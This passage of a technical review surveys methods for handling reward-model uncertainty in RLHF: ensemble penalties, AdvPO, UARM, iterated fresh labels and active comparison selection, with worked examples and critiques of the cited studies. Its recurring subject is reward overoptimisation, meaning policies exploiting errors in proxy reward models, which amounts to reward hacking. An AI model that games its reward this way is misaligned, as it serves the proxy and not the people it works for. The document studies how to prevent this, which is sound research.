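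*Trust or Escalate* (2024) set its confidence threshold to guarantee a chosen level of agreement with people. In one test, its judges gave verdicts on 62.1 per cent of comparisons and agreed with people on 85.5 per cent of those. People disagreed more on the comparisons where the system abstained, with an average of 81.5 per cent of annotators siding with the majority, compared with 90.2 per cent on the rest. Some abstentions therefore reflect disagreement among people that a better judge could not remove.

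A confidence threshold also misses the cases described in *Cherry-pick Override* (2026), where judges confidently pick a side even though some of the evidence supports a claim and some refutes it. The paper adds "conflicting" as a separate verdict, so that the decision to withhold judgement doesn't depend on the judge's confidence alone.

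## Penalising uncertain rewards during optimisation

The usual way to handle an uncertain reward during optimisation is to lower it. A policy in training produces far too many responses to refer the doubtful ones to a person, as a panel of judges can do with doubtful comparisons. *RewardUQ* distinguishes this penalty from filtering, which discards responses with uncertain rewards. The penalty can use any estimate of uncertainty, including the Laplace variances and LoRA ensembles described in earlier sections.

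An earlier section introduced the main conservative rewards: the minimum (or worst case), the variance-weighted reward r̄ − λV and the lower confidence bound r̄ − cu. Here r̄, V and u are the mean, variance and standard deviation of the K members' scores, and λ and c set the strength of the penalty. (Earlier formulas used λ for the weight on KL divergence, which is β here.) With λ and c both at 0.5, a standard deviation of 0.2 lowers the reward by 0.02 under the variance penalty and 0.1 under the confidence bound. A standard deviation of 3 lowers it by 4.5 and 1.5 respectively. The variance penalty is therefore the smaller of the two when members disagree slightly and the larger when they disagree a lot.

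### One formula for the mean, the minimum and the variance penalty

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives these rules, apart from the confidence bound, from an imagined game. An adversary may change how much weight each member's score gets, in order to make the reward as low as possible. It starts from equal weights and pays β times the KL divergence for moving away from them. For weights q₁, …, q_K that sum to one, the adversary minimises

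Σ q_k r_k + β Σ q_k log(K q_k)

Setting the derivatives to zero gives weights proportional to e^(−r_k/β), so the lowest scores count most. Substituting these weights back into the expression gives the effective reward:

−β log E[e^(−r/β)]

where E is the plain average over the members. When β is very large, the adversary cannot afford to change the weights, and the effective reward is the mean. As β approaches zero, all the weight goes to the lowest score, which gives the minimum. In between, the formula expands into a series:

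r̄ − V/(2β) + S/(6β²) − …

Here S is the average cubed deviation from the mean, which is negative when a few scores lie far below the rest. Stopping after the second term gives the variance penalty with λ = 1/(2β), which is exact if the scores follow a normal distribution.

Suppose five members score a response at 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2. The mean is 2 and the variance is 4.

| β | Mean | Variance-penalised | Exact formula | Minimum |
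| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 2 | 1.8 | 1.78 | −2 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | −0.42 | −2 |
| 0.25 | 2 | −6 | −1.60 | −2 |

At β = 1, the adversary puts 97 per cent of the weight on the dissenting member. The variance here divides by the number of members, K, as in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. Dividing by K − 1, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* does, would change the penalised reward from 0 to −0.5. At β = 0.25, the variance penalty gives −6, which is far below any member's score, so no reweighting of the members could produce it. Adding the third term of the series does not always help. At β = 1, it moves the estimate from 0 to −2, further from the exact value.

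The variance penalty also ignores the direction of the disagreement. If the scores are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, the mean and variance are the same as before, so the penalised reward is again 0 at β = 1. The exact formula gives 1.22, just above the lowest score, because the adversary can lower the reward only by shifting weight away from the member that gave the 6.

The paper's abstract presents two routes to the formula, one Bayesian and one adversarial, but only the adversarial route makes uncertainty lower the reward. The Bayesian route treats e^(r/β) as the probability that a response is "optimal" and averages it over the possible rewards. This gives β log E[e^(r/β)], which is 2.78 in the first example and never below the mean. If the members' average were an unbiased estimate of the true reward for every response the policy might produce, a developer who wanted the highest expected reward would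 use the mean. The case for a penalty therefore depends on expecting the policy to exploit the members' mistakes, not on uncertainty alone.

The paper recommends λ = 1/(2β) as a default, with β taken from the policy's own KL penalty, so that λ needs no tuning. It acknowledges that β serves a different purpose in each place and that it equates the two for simplicity. The resulting penalties can be very large. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* used a KL penalty coefficient of 0.01 in most of its best runs, which would imply λ = 50, a hundred times the λ used in those runs. The paper proposing the default doesn't test its theory experimentally, and a variance estimate from five ensemble members has a typical error of about 71 per cent.

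### When subtracting disagreement should help

A variance penalty makes the reward more accurate only if disagreement accompanies overestimation. Write the mean score as the true reward plus an error e, which is positive when the members overrate a response. The penalised reward then misses the truth by e − λV. Across responses, the variance of this gap is

Var(e) − 2λ Cov(e, V) + λ² Var(V)

which is lowest at λ = Cov(e, V)/Var(V). If disagreement is unrelated to overestimation, the best λ is zero, and any positive value just adds noise. It isn't enough for disagreement to predict the size of the error, because the members may disagree just as much about responses they underrate.

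Optimisation favours high scores, so it makes overestimates more common. Subtracting a penalty for uncertainty may still be the wrong correction. Suppose the true rewards of a group of responses are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and the scores add unbiased noise that also has variance 1. Responses that score 2 and −2 then have expected true rewards of 1 and −1. The best correction moves doubtful scores towards the average, whereas a variance penalty lowers both scores.

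Neither correction catches an exploit that every ensemble member rewards equally. Gleave and Irving found a weak correlation between disagreement and error, which also suggests that any gain would be limited. However, they measured this correlation on ordinary summaries, not on responses from a policy that had been exploiting the reward model.

### The main experiment on ensemble penalties

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested the penalties against such policies, using a gold reward model in place of people. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, the gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the proxy reward models had 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion. Each ensemble had five members. The policy wrote two responses to each of 46,000 prompts, and the gold model labelled the better one. In half the experiments, the team flipped 25 per cent of the labels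 at random to imitate disagreement among annotators.

Under best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses per prompt, all three ways of combining 44-million-parameter reward models (mean, minimum and variance-weighted) beat the average single model. The final gold score was up to about 30 per cent higher with clean labels and 75 per cent higher with noisy ones (the abstract gives 70 per cent). Only the mean showed overoptimisation, and only with noisy labels.

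Percentages of a reward depend on where its zero is set, so win rates are easier to interpret. The next table shows how often the gold model scored the response obtained using the ensemble higher than the one obtained using a single reward model, with 25 per cent label noise and λ = 0.5.

| Optimisation | Reward model size | Mean | Variance-weighted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-n | 7 million | 57.7% | 61.3% |
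| Best-of-n | 44 million | 57.8% | 58.2% |
| Best-of-n | 1.3 billion | 72.3% | 73.8% |
| PPO | 7 million | 50.8% | 59.0% |
| PPO | 1.3 billion | 56.2% | 63.1% |

Under best-of-n, most of the improvement came from averaging, and the uncertainty penalty added between 0.4 and 3.6 percentage points. Under PPO, the penalty added seven or eight points. This is consistent with the penalty mattering most when the policy can move far from its starting point, although the PPO win rates varied by more than three points depending on which single model the ensemble was compared with.

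Without a KL penalty, both conservative rewards reduced overoptimisation under PPO but didn't eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it with no notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, and the policy then improved much less. When PPO ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000 with the smaller penalty, the ensembles' gold scores stayed near their peak.

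The team also tracked how much the ensemble members disagreed during PPO. With noisy labels, the variance grew by about 2.5 times when the policy optimised the mean, but by only about 20 per cent when it optimised a variance-weighted reward with λ = 0.1. The policy that optimised the mean was evidently moving towards responses that some members overrated. This supports the penalty better than a correlation on ordinary text does, but the variance is averaged over many responses, so it doesn't show that the penalty fell on the right ones.

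The results changed little across most of the λ values tested. Ensembles of four reward models did noticeably better than ensembles of three, and adding a fifth model helped little. A reward model's loss on held-out comparisons did not predict whether a policy would overoptimise it. The model with the highest loss was not overoptimised in best-of-n, while others with lower losses were.

Penalising disagreement between reward models does not prevent factual errors that none of them detects. When asked for an analogy for cloud computing, the PPO policy trained on a single reward model repeated itself at length about "the future of technology", a failure that the penalised policies mostly avoided. But when asked for the airport nearest to Seattle, the penalised policies placed Seattle-Tacoma 43 and 70 miles away, although it is about 14 miles from the city centre.

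### Why human labels give a less favourable result

Eisenstein and colleagues trained reward models on human comparisons and found that ensembles reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. They mainly tested the mean reward, but the source of the labels probably explains part of the difference.

Random label flips make training harder, but they do not teach the ensemble members a shared preference for features such as length or lists. Human labels can contain consistent preferences of this kind, and because every member learns them, they do not cause disagreement. Flipping labels therefore produces more of the errors that an ensemble can detect and fewer of those it can't.

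The amount of overoptimisation an experiment detects also depends on which model scores the final policy. In the gold-model experiment, the same model labelled the data and scored the final policy. If it overvalued length, a policy that wrote longer answers would count as better, not as overoptimised. Eisenstein and colleagues found more overoptimisation with an evaluator that had not seen the training comparisons than with one that had.

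The two studies also used different tasks and models, so their results do not isolate the effect of the labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* calls for replication on other datasets and with larger models. Its finding that conservative rewards "practically" eliminate overoptimisation is best read as applying to reward models that imperfectly copy a known reward function.

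### Penalising the policy as a whole

An ensemble penalty assumes the worst case separately for each response, even though no single reward function may produce all of those worst cases. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) instead look for the single reward function that is worst for the policy as a whole. Their method, AdvPO, needs only one reward model. It keeps the model's backbone fixed and lets the weights of the linear head vary within a region around their trained values. It trains the policy to maximise its reward under the least favourable weights in that region.

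The worst case has a simple formula. Let g be the policy's average feature vector minus the average for a set of reference responses, such as answers that annotators approved. The penalty is

b √(gᵀ M⁻¹ g)

where b sets the size of the region, and M summarises the features in the training data, much like the matrix H for a Bayesian linear head.

Suppose a policy gives two responses equally often, and their features are +1 and −1 in a direction where the head's weight has a standard deviation of 1. With b = 1, penalising each response separately lowers the average reward by 1. But any error in the weight that raises one response's reward lowers the other's by the same amount, so the policy's average reward is unaffected. AdvPO therefore applies no penalty if the reference responses' features in that direction also average zero. Zhang and colleagues prove that their method is never more pessimistic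 than penalties on individual responses. Subtracting the reference responses also removes uncertainty about features that the policy and the references share.

AdvPO can underestimate uncertainty because its matrix M adds up the features of the chosen and rejected responses separately, while the Bayesian linear head described earlier uses the difference between them. Suppose that in each of 100 comparisons, one response is a unit longer than average, the other is a unit shorter, and both have one unit of humour. These comparisons contain no information about the value of humour, so the difference-based formula leaves the standard deviation of its weight at the prior value of 1. With the same prior, AdvPO's matrix gives 0.07, because it counts all 200 responses as evidence about humour. AdvPO's uncertainty about a feature can therefore shrink as the feature appears in more responses, even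 if annotators' choices reveal nothing about its value.

AdvPO also inherits the limits of a linear head. For example, it cannot represent a reward that rises with length and then falls. In a synthetic test with known rewards, Zhang and colleagues found that their uncertainty estimate rose as the proxy and gold scores diverged. They report that AdvPO outperformed ordinary PPO and earlier uncertainty penalties on Anthropic's dialogues and TL;DR summaries, in evaluations that included human judgement.

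*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) takes a more moderate approach and combines the ordinary reward with the minimum over an ensemble. With equal weights on the mean and minimum, the response that scored 3, 3, 3, 3 and −2 would get a reward of 0.

### Limiting movement where rewards are uncertain

Uncertainty can also control how far the policy may move. Banerjee and Gopalan (2024), in *Towards Reliable Alignment*, leave the rewards unchanged and weight the KL constraint by each response's variance σ²:

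E[σ²(x, y) · log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))] ≤ ε

Raising the probability of a response is meant to use up more of the allowance ε when its reward is uncertain. The variance σ² is estimated from ten reward models that share a frozen backbone, so it leaves out errors that come from the backbone. It may also include the free constants in the models' scores.

A variance-weighted constraint provably makes the optimised policy less likely to be worse than the original one. In a simulation with 1,000 possible responses, the weighted and unweighted methods had almost the same average return, 4.644 and 4.643. When the reward variances ranged from 3 to 100, the standard deviation of the return was 0.04 with weighting and 0.13 without. When they ranged only from 70 to 100, it was 0.12 with weighting and 0.14 without. The method helps more when uncertainty differs more between responses.

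The proof assumes that the reward errors are unbiased, normally distributed and independent across responses. A reward model that overrates long responses violates the last assumption, because its errors on them go in the same direction. Correlated errors like these are the main concern in overoptimisation.

The proof also uses a different constraint from the language-model experiments. Its constraint limits the squared change in each response's probability, weighted by variance, so moving away from an uncertain response counts as much as moving towards it. The weighted KL formula can become negative when the policy moves away from an uncertain response. Suppose two responses start at 50 per cent each and have variances of 1 and 9. Shifting the policy to 60 per cent for the first and 40 per cent for the second makes the weighted sum −0.69, which lets the policy change more elsewhere.

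Banerjee and Gopalan state that the best policy under the weighted KL constraint is proportional to π₀ · exp(r/(βσ²)), and compare this with the Sharpe ratio in finance, which divides an investment's return by its risk. The formula can't be right in general, because adding 10 to every reward doesn't change which policy is best but makes the formula favour low-variance responses far more strongly. The correct solution subtracts a constant that depends on the prompt from the reward before dividing by βσ².

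### Shrinking the update

Many recent systems replace PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), where uncertain rewards cause a further problem. For each prompt, GRPO samples a group of responses. It calculates each response's advantage by subtracting the group's mean reward from the response's reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The advantage determines how strongly training raises or lowers the response's probability, so one badly overrated response can distort the updates for the whole group.

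Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, illustrate this with a prompt asking for a brief tip. A concise, useful answer scores 8 and a bloated one scores 20. The group mean is 9, so the good answer gets an advantage of −0.15 and the bad one +1.66. Their method, UARM, reduces the influence of uncertain scores in three steps:

1. Train the reward model on ratings to predict a series of quantiles, and use the median as the reward.
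2. Apply conformal prediction, which uses held-out ratings to set the width of prediction intervals. UARM finds how many neighbouring quantile bands it needs to cover 90 per cent of the held-out ratings, then uses the narrowest block with that many bands as the interval for each new response.
3. Convert the width of each interval into a noise variance n, and subtract the group's average noise from the variance of its rewards to estimate the variance s² of the true rewards. Multiply the response's advantage by s²/(s² + n), and use s in place of the group's standard deviation.

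The multiplier makes the same correction towards the average as in the earlier example with unbiased noise, so UARM has a clearer statistical justification than subtracting a variance. But it leaves the group mean unchanged. Suppose the noise variance is 100 for the bloated answer and 1 for the other three responses in the group. The bloated answer's advantage falls from 1.66 to 0.40, while the useful answer's goes from −0.15 to −0.22. Training still reinforces the bad answer and discourages the good one, because the multiplier can weaken an update but can't reverse it.

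The noise variance also looks too large. For a normal distribution, a 90 per cent interval is about 3.3 standard deviations wide, but UARM divides the full width by 1.64, which doubles the estimated standard deviation and quadruples the variance. If the average noise then exceeds the variance of the group's rewards, every advantage shrinks almost to zero and the policy learns very little from that prompt.

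The conformal guarantee applies to responses like those in the calibration set. As optimisation proceeds, the policy's responses become less like them, a limitation Pan and colleagues acknowledge. The intervals also describe the spread of ratings, so they can be wide when annotators disagree, even if the reward model has plenty of data.

The UARM experiments tested predictions on three fixed datasets. On the half of the responses with the lowest estimated uncertainty under each method, UARM explained 54.3 per cent of the variance in HelpSteer ratings, compared with 52.7 per cent for the best alternative and 39.5 per cent for a deep ensemble. On UltraFeedback, the figures were 79.4, 77.0 and 63.2 per cent. According to the abstract, UARM reduces reward hacking and improves alignment, but the paper contains no experiment that trains a policy with it and leaves such tests to future work.

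### What a penalty costs

A conservative reward can penalise a good answer for being unusual. Suppose all five ensemble members score a familiar answer 2, but score a new one 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1. Suppose also that the new answer's true reward is 3, equal to its mean score. Its variance is 2, so its variance-weighted reward is higher than the familiar answer's only if λ is below 0.5. If the reward is the minimum score, the new answer gets 1 and the familiar one gets 2. In a long training run, the policy may stop producing such answers, and their quality is then never discovered.

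The right λ depends on the scale of the rewards and on how closely disagreement tracks overestimation, which a developer can't measure without outside labels. Results in the gold-model experiment were stable across values of λ, which is reassuring, but the experiment used only one dataset and one way of adding noise.

The main practical argument for AdvPO and UARM is that they need only one backbone pass per response, so they use less memory and computation than a full ensemble.

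### A stronger KL penalty, or fresh labels

A KL penalty needs no ensemble. It slows every departure from the original policy, including movement towards exploits that work on every ensemble member, but it also slows improvements. In the gold-model experiment, a small KL penalty combined with an ensemble worked better than a large KL penalty without one. The two are complementary, because the ensemble lowers rewards where its members disagree and the KL penalty limits the damage where they share the same error.

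Fresh labels can correct shared errors, not just limit them. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* tested four rounds of feedback in a similar simulated set-up. In each round, a gold model labelled the current policy's responses to 1,000 prompts. The researchers then trained a new reward model of 70 or 160 million parameters and optimised a 410-million-parameter policy against it, with a KL penalty of only 0.0001. After the first round, the gold score fell below zero at KL divergences above about 200. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at those divergences.

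The most effective approach was to train each new reward model on the labels from all rounds so far and restart the policy from its original weights. Averaging the reward models from different rounds did no better than using the latest one alone. Ensembles of the larger reward models performed nearly as well as pooling the labels, even though their older members had not been trained on responses from the later policies.

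The gains from fresh labels diminished after three rounds, and some overoptimisation remained after four. Policies that continued from the previous round's weights often failed to recover once they had overoptimised, so fresh labels work best if the developer also discards such a policy.

The study did not compare fresh labels with an ensemble penalty at equal cost, and its labels came from a gold model, which is cheaper and more consistent than people. Real annotation budgets are small, so it makes sense to use outside judgement where it is most needed. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* cites a method by Xu and colleagues (2026) that sends responses to a stronger language-model judge when the reward model is uncertain. This replaces a doubtful reward with new evidence instead of lowering it, but it still depends on detecting when the reward model is uncertain.

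## Using uncertainty to choose which comparisons to collect

A developer with a limited labelling budget can use the reward model's uncertainty to choose which comparisons to label. Gleave and Irving tried this with existing pairs of summaries and did no better than random choice. Several later studies report large savings in labels, mostly by generating new responses during training and choosing which two to compare.

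### The online loop as a duelling bandit

Online data collection repeats six steps, usually for a batch of prompts at a time:

1. Draw a prompt.
2. Sample several responses from the current policy.
3. Use a selection rule to pick two of them.
4. Ask an annotator which is better.
5. Update the reward model on the answer.
6. Update the policy against the new reward model.

In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly chooses an action and sees only the result of that action. In a contextual duelling bandit, the learner sees a context, chooses two actions and finds out only which one won. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Alignment for LLMs*, describe the online loop as a contextual duelling bandit, with the prompt as the context and the two responses as the actions.

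The standard measure of a bad choice is regret. If y* is the best response to the prompt, the regret from comparing y with y′ is

P(y* beats y) + P(y* beats y′) − 1

If y* would beat one response 70 per cent of the time and the other 60 per cent, the regret is 0.3. If both responses are as good as y*, the regret is zero.

How much regret matters depends on who gives the labels. When a chatbot's users are asked to choose between two answers, both answers should be good, so the developer wants low total regret. Bad answers matter less when paid annotators read them, so the developer can focus on getting a good final policy from as few labels as possible.

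### How each rule picks a pair

The usual practice is to compare two random responses, which Dwaracherla and colleagues call passive exploration. Boltzmann exploration draws each response with probability proportional to exp(r/τ), where r is the response's score from a single reward model and τ is a temperature. A low temperature favours the highest-scoring responses, but the method does not account for uncertainty in the scores.

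**Thompson sampling**, which dates from 1933, acts on one randomly drawn reward function. With an ensemble, it chooses the response that a randomly drawn member scores highest. Double Thompson sampling then chooses a second response in the same way. If both members score the same response highest, it redraws the second member, and after a set number of failed redraws it chooses a random response instead. Responses that no member scores highest are therefore rarely compared.

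**Optimism** means judging each response by a high but plausible estimate of its reward. A simple version ranks responses by an upper confidence bound, r̄ + cu, where r̄ is the mean of the members' scores, u is their standard deviation and c is a constant. *RewardUQ* uses this bound as the upper end of its reward intervals. A response can rank highly because it is good or because its reward is uncertain. If it turns out to be bad, the new labels lower its bound and the rule selects other responses.

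**Information-directed selection**, or infomax, picks the pair of sampled responses for which the ensemble members' predicted choice probabilities vary most. It uses the variance rule that Gleave and Irving tested, applied to every pair.

| Four members' probabilities | Mean | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.9, 0.8, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

Infomax picks the second pair, where the label will be evidence against either the first two members or the last two. Dwaracherla and colleagues divide by three instead of four, which gives 0.167 but doesn't change the ranking.

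The rules can choose quite different pairs. Suppose four members score four responses to one prompt as follows.

| Response | Member 1 | Member 2 | Member 3 | Member 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 3 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| C | 1 | −3 | 1 | −3 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Double Thompson sampling compares A with B, since every ensemble member scores one of them highest. The upper confidence bound also picks A and B if c is 1, but C replaces B once c exceeds about 2.1. Infomax compares C with D, a pair with a variance of 0.117, compared with 0.040 for A and B. Labelling that pair would give the reward model the most information about a single comparison, but all four members already score both responses below A and B.

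### Better rewards for a fixed policy

Dwaracherla and colleagues tested these ideas without updating the policy. For each prompt, Gemini Nano generated 100 responses, and the rule being tested chose two to compare. The preference labels came from a simulator built on the much larger Gemini Pro and trained on Anthropic's human preference data. After every 32 labels, the team updated the reward model, which had ten heads for the rules that use uncertainty and one head for the others. To measure progress, they used the reward model to pick the best of 100 responses to each new prompt and calculated how likely the simulator was to prefer that pick to an ordinary Nano response.

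Double Thompson sampling did best, averaged over five seeds. It matched the result of 30,000 passive comparisons with about a tenth as many labels. Boltzmann exploration was the best rule without uncertainty estimates, but it fell well short of double Thompson sampling. Infomax did very well early on and then dropped far behind double Thompson sampling. The team suggests this is because infomax collects information whether or not it helps to find good responses, as with C and D above.

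The test also suits double Thompson sampling, because a best-of-100 choice depends mainly on ranking the top few candidates correctly, and this rule compares those candidates. Its advantage might have been smaller if the test had measured accuracy on random pairs. The ten-head reward model could also have been more accurate only because it averaged several heads, although its loss on single labels was similar to that of the one-head model.

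### Updating the policy as labels arrive

Asghari and colleagues at Google DeepMind let the policy improve during data collection. The policy and reward model both started from a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. The simulated annotator was a reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on human feedback. The team compared four methods using a pool of 200,000 training prompts on topics including writing, coding and mathematics.

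| Method | Source of responses | Model updates | Pair to label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Offline | Original policy | After collecting all the labels | Random |
| Periodic | Latest retrained policy | Retraining every 25,600 labels | Random |
| Online | Current policy | Every 64 labels | Random two of 16 responses |
| Information-directed | Current policy | Every 64 labels | The pair of the 16 with the largest variance in choice probability |

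The information-directed method used a reward model with one main head and an ensemble of 100 members. Each member summed the outputs of a trained head and a fixed, random prior head, for the reason given in the section on epinets. Only the main head's loss trained the backbone. Together, these heads increased the number of parameters by well under 5 per cent.

Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs, and many of them would not be worth labeling. One prompt asked whether a comment about water intake was positive or negative. The lowest-variance pair was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", while the highest-variance pair was "positive" and "Neutral."

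When earlier online methods updated the policy this often, performance rose and then collapsed. The basic update changes the probability of a response in proportion to p − ½, where p is the predicted chance that it beats the response it is paired with. Asghari and colleagues added a small positive constant ε, which they call an affirmative nudge, to make the signal p − ½ + ε. This prevented the collapse without a lower learning rate.

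With fewer than 20,000 labels, the information-directed method matched the win rate that the offline method reached with 200,000. By then it had made about 310 rounds of updates, and the periodic method would not yet have retrained.

### How much of the saving comes from uncertainty

The tenfold saving reflects several changes. Unlike the offline method, the information-directed method used responses from the current policy, updated both models continually, added the nudge and chose pairs by their variance. It also trained the policy partly on the highest- and lowest-scoring of 16 responses, whereas the offline method used random pairs.

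The comparison with the online method is a fairer test of uncertainty, because that method shared all these changes except choosing pairs by variance. The information-directed method did better, but Asghari and colleagues show this only as a curve and don't state how many labels it saved. The information-directed method's reward model also had an MLP head instead of a linear one, but this probably matters little, since they found that an MLP head did not help the other methods.

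Liu and colleagues' method, SEA (sample-efficient alignment), needed between a fifth and a half as many labels as a baseline that also updated the policy online but compared random responses. The task was summarising Reddit posts, with Pythia policies of 1 to 6.9 billion parameters and an 8-billion-parameter reward model as the annotator. For each prompt, the policy wrote 20 summaries, and SEA used an ensemble of 20 heads on a small frozen backbone to choose two to compare. It picks the first by Thompson sampling. If the annotators are paid, the second is the response for which the heads disagree most about whether it would beat the first.

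Part of this saving comes from artificial labels. After the first 1,000 labels, SEA trains the policy on a mixture in which a random ensemble member, instead of the annotator, labels about 30 per cent of the comparisons. In tests on the smallest policy, active selection improved on random pairs, and adding the artificial labels improved results further. With the policy kept fixed, as in the work of Dwaracherla and colleagues, progress stopped once the reward model had converged.

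The best rule also depended on the goal. Double Thompson sampling produced the best responses during data collection, and infomax the worst. SEA's mixed rule produced the best final policy, followed by infomax and then double Thompson sampling. Liu and colleagues explain that two similarly good responses give direct preference optimisation (DPO) and related methods little to learn from. This may also explain why infomax worked for Asghari and colleagues after doing worse in the earlier experiment with a fixed policy. If the policy keeps improving, even the most informative pairs come from its recent, better responses. Neither study tested that explanation.

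### The thousandfold projection

Asghari and colleagues also projected that one million labels collected with their method would match a billion collected offline, a 1,000-fold saving. This is an extrapolation, since no run used more than 200,000 prompts. They fitted the win rate w after n labels with the curve

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 (n/a)^(−b)

where a and b differ between methods. Setting two such curves equal shows that the number of offline labels needed grows as a power of the number of information-directed labels, and that the power is the ratio of their values of b. Going from 20,000 labels matching 200,000 to one million matching a billion implies a ratio of about 2.2. If it were 1.8, the saving at one million labels would be about 230-fold.

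The formula also assumes that both win rates keep rising towards 100 per cent. In the earlier experiment by Dwaracherla and colleagues, every method's win rate appeared to level off, which they attribute to the reward model's limited capacity. If the information-directed method levelled off before a million labels, the projection would be too high. The tenfold saving was measured, so it doesn't depend on the formula.

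### Optimism without an ensemble

A policy can also explore without an explicit estimate of uncertainty. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) does this by adding an exploration bonus to DPO.

The paper first shows why sampling from the current policy can fail. Suppose there are only two possible responses and the original policy almost never produces the better one. Annotators then almost never see it, so we can't learn from their labels that it is better. The number of labels needed can grow exponentially as the KL penalty β gets smaller. With β = 0.01, the paper's theorem gives a case where online DPO can remain clearly worse than the best policy for about 134,000 labels.

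Their method, XPO, compares a response from the current policy with one from the original policy π₀. It then chooses the policy π that minimises

DPO loss + α Σ log π(ỹ)

where the ỹ are the responses drawn from π₀ so far and α sets the size of the bonus. The second term is lower if π gives less probability to these familiar responses, which leaves more for unfamiliar ones.

The connection with optimism comes from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty. If π is the best policy for a reward function r, then for every response y

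r(y) − β log(π(y)/π₀(y)) = V

where V is the highest penalised reward that any policy can achieve. Only differences in reward matter, so the average reward of π₀'s responses can be set to zero. Averaging the equation over those responses then gives

V = −β · E[log π(y)] + a constant

A policy that makes the familiar responses unlikely therefore implies a reward function under which much better responses exist. XPO favours such policies as long as they fit the comparisons. If annotators reject the unfamiliar responses, the DPO loss rises and outweighs the bonus.

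Cen and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar bonus at about the same time in VPO (value-incentivised preference optimisation). According to Xie and colleagues, both groups found that exploration helped. In their own preliminary experiment, XPO matched other versions of DPO with significantly less preference data. When Liu and colleagues reproduced XPO, it gave a small improvement for the 1-billion-parameter policy but did worse than random pairs for the larger ones. With GPT-4o mini as the annotator, it eventually did better than random pairs.

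### What the guarantees assume

Some of these rules have proven guarantees. A no-regret guarantee means that the average regret per comparison approaches zero as the number of comparisons grows. For example, if the total regret after T comparisons is √T, the average is 0.1 after 100 comparisons and 0.01 after 10,000. XPO instead guarantees a nearly optimal final policy after a reasonable number of labels, even if the original policy rarely produces good responses.

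These results rely on strong assumptions. XPO's proof assumes that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model and that rewards are bounded, and it needs conditions on how hard the space of responses is to explore. According to Xie and colleagues, VPO's guarantee covers only rewards that are linear in known features, and its bound depends exponentially on the KL parameter.

Exact Thompson sampling requires sampling from the true posterior over reward functions and searching every possible response. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that neither is feasible for a language model. They use an ensemble in place of the posterior and search only 20 sampled responses, so the theory motivates their method but does not guarantee its performance.

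Low regret can also be the wrong target. A rule with zero regret would always compare two equally good responses, so the annotator's choice between them would be random.

### Pairs with a large gap in quality

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (*ActiveUltraFeedback*, 2026) found evidence of this problem when they used selection rules to build datasets. For each of about 60,000 prompts, 30 open-weight models of very different sizes wrote responses. An ensemble of MLP heads on a frozen backbone scored the responses, a selection rule picked two of them, and a language-model judge labelled the better one. They then trained a new reward model and a DPO policy on each dataset, both starting from an 8-billion-parameter model.

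Two proposed rules aim to pair responses that differ widely in quality. Double reverse Thompson sampling pairs the best response under one random draw of the rewards with the worst under another. DeltaUCB picks the pair with the largest optimistic gap, which is the upper bound on one response's reward minus the lower bound on the other's. Another rule, MaxMinLCB, is more cautious. It picks a response that is likely to beat every rival and pairs it with the strongest of them.

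| Rule | Responses judged per prompt | Gain of DPO policy | Gain of reward model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random pair | 2 | 0.046 | 0.278 |
| Infomax | 2 | 0.016 | 0.297 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.023 | 0.224 |
| MaxMinLCB | 2 | 0.016 | 0.230 |
| Double reverse Thompson sampling | 2 | 0.127 | 0.312 |
| DeltaUCB | 2 | 0.120 | 0.339 |
| Best and worst according to the judge | 30 | 0.111 | 0.318 |
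| Small Qwen model against large one | 0 | 0.137 | 0.100 |

The policy's gain is averaged over four benchmarks, and the reward model's gain is measured on RewardBench 2. The team treats differences below 0.008 for policies and 0.02 for reward models as insignificant. Infomax, double Thompson sampling and MaxMinLCB all produced worse policies than random pairs, though infomax matched random pairs for reward modelling. The two new rules did much better, and their policies trained on 5,000 to 10,000 comparisons outperformed those trained on 60,000 random ones.

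It is unclear how much the uncertainty estimates contributed to this success. The last two rows show that pairs with a large gap in quality can train a good DPO policy without any uncertainty estimate. The study did not include the most useful comparison, which would have been a rule that pairs the responses with the highest and lowest mean scores from the ensemble.

The poor results for infomax and double Thompson sampling also need careful interpretation, because the study used simplified versions. Its infomax combines the separate reward intervals of the two responses. Suppose four ensemble members score response A at 2, 1, −1 and −2, and each scores response B 1 lower. All four give A a 73 per cent chance of winning, so the variance in choice probability is zero. But separate intervals of one standard deviation either side of each response's mean imply a chance anywhere from 10 to 98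 per cent, so the simplified rule might well select this pair. The study's version of Thompson sampling draws each response's reward separately, so a draw need not match any one member's scores.

The effect also depends on the training method. With IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO, random pairs and double Thompson sampling did much better than they had with DPO, though only on large datasets.

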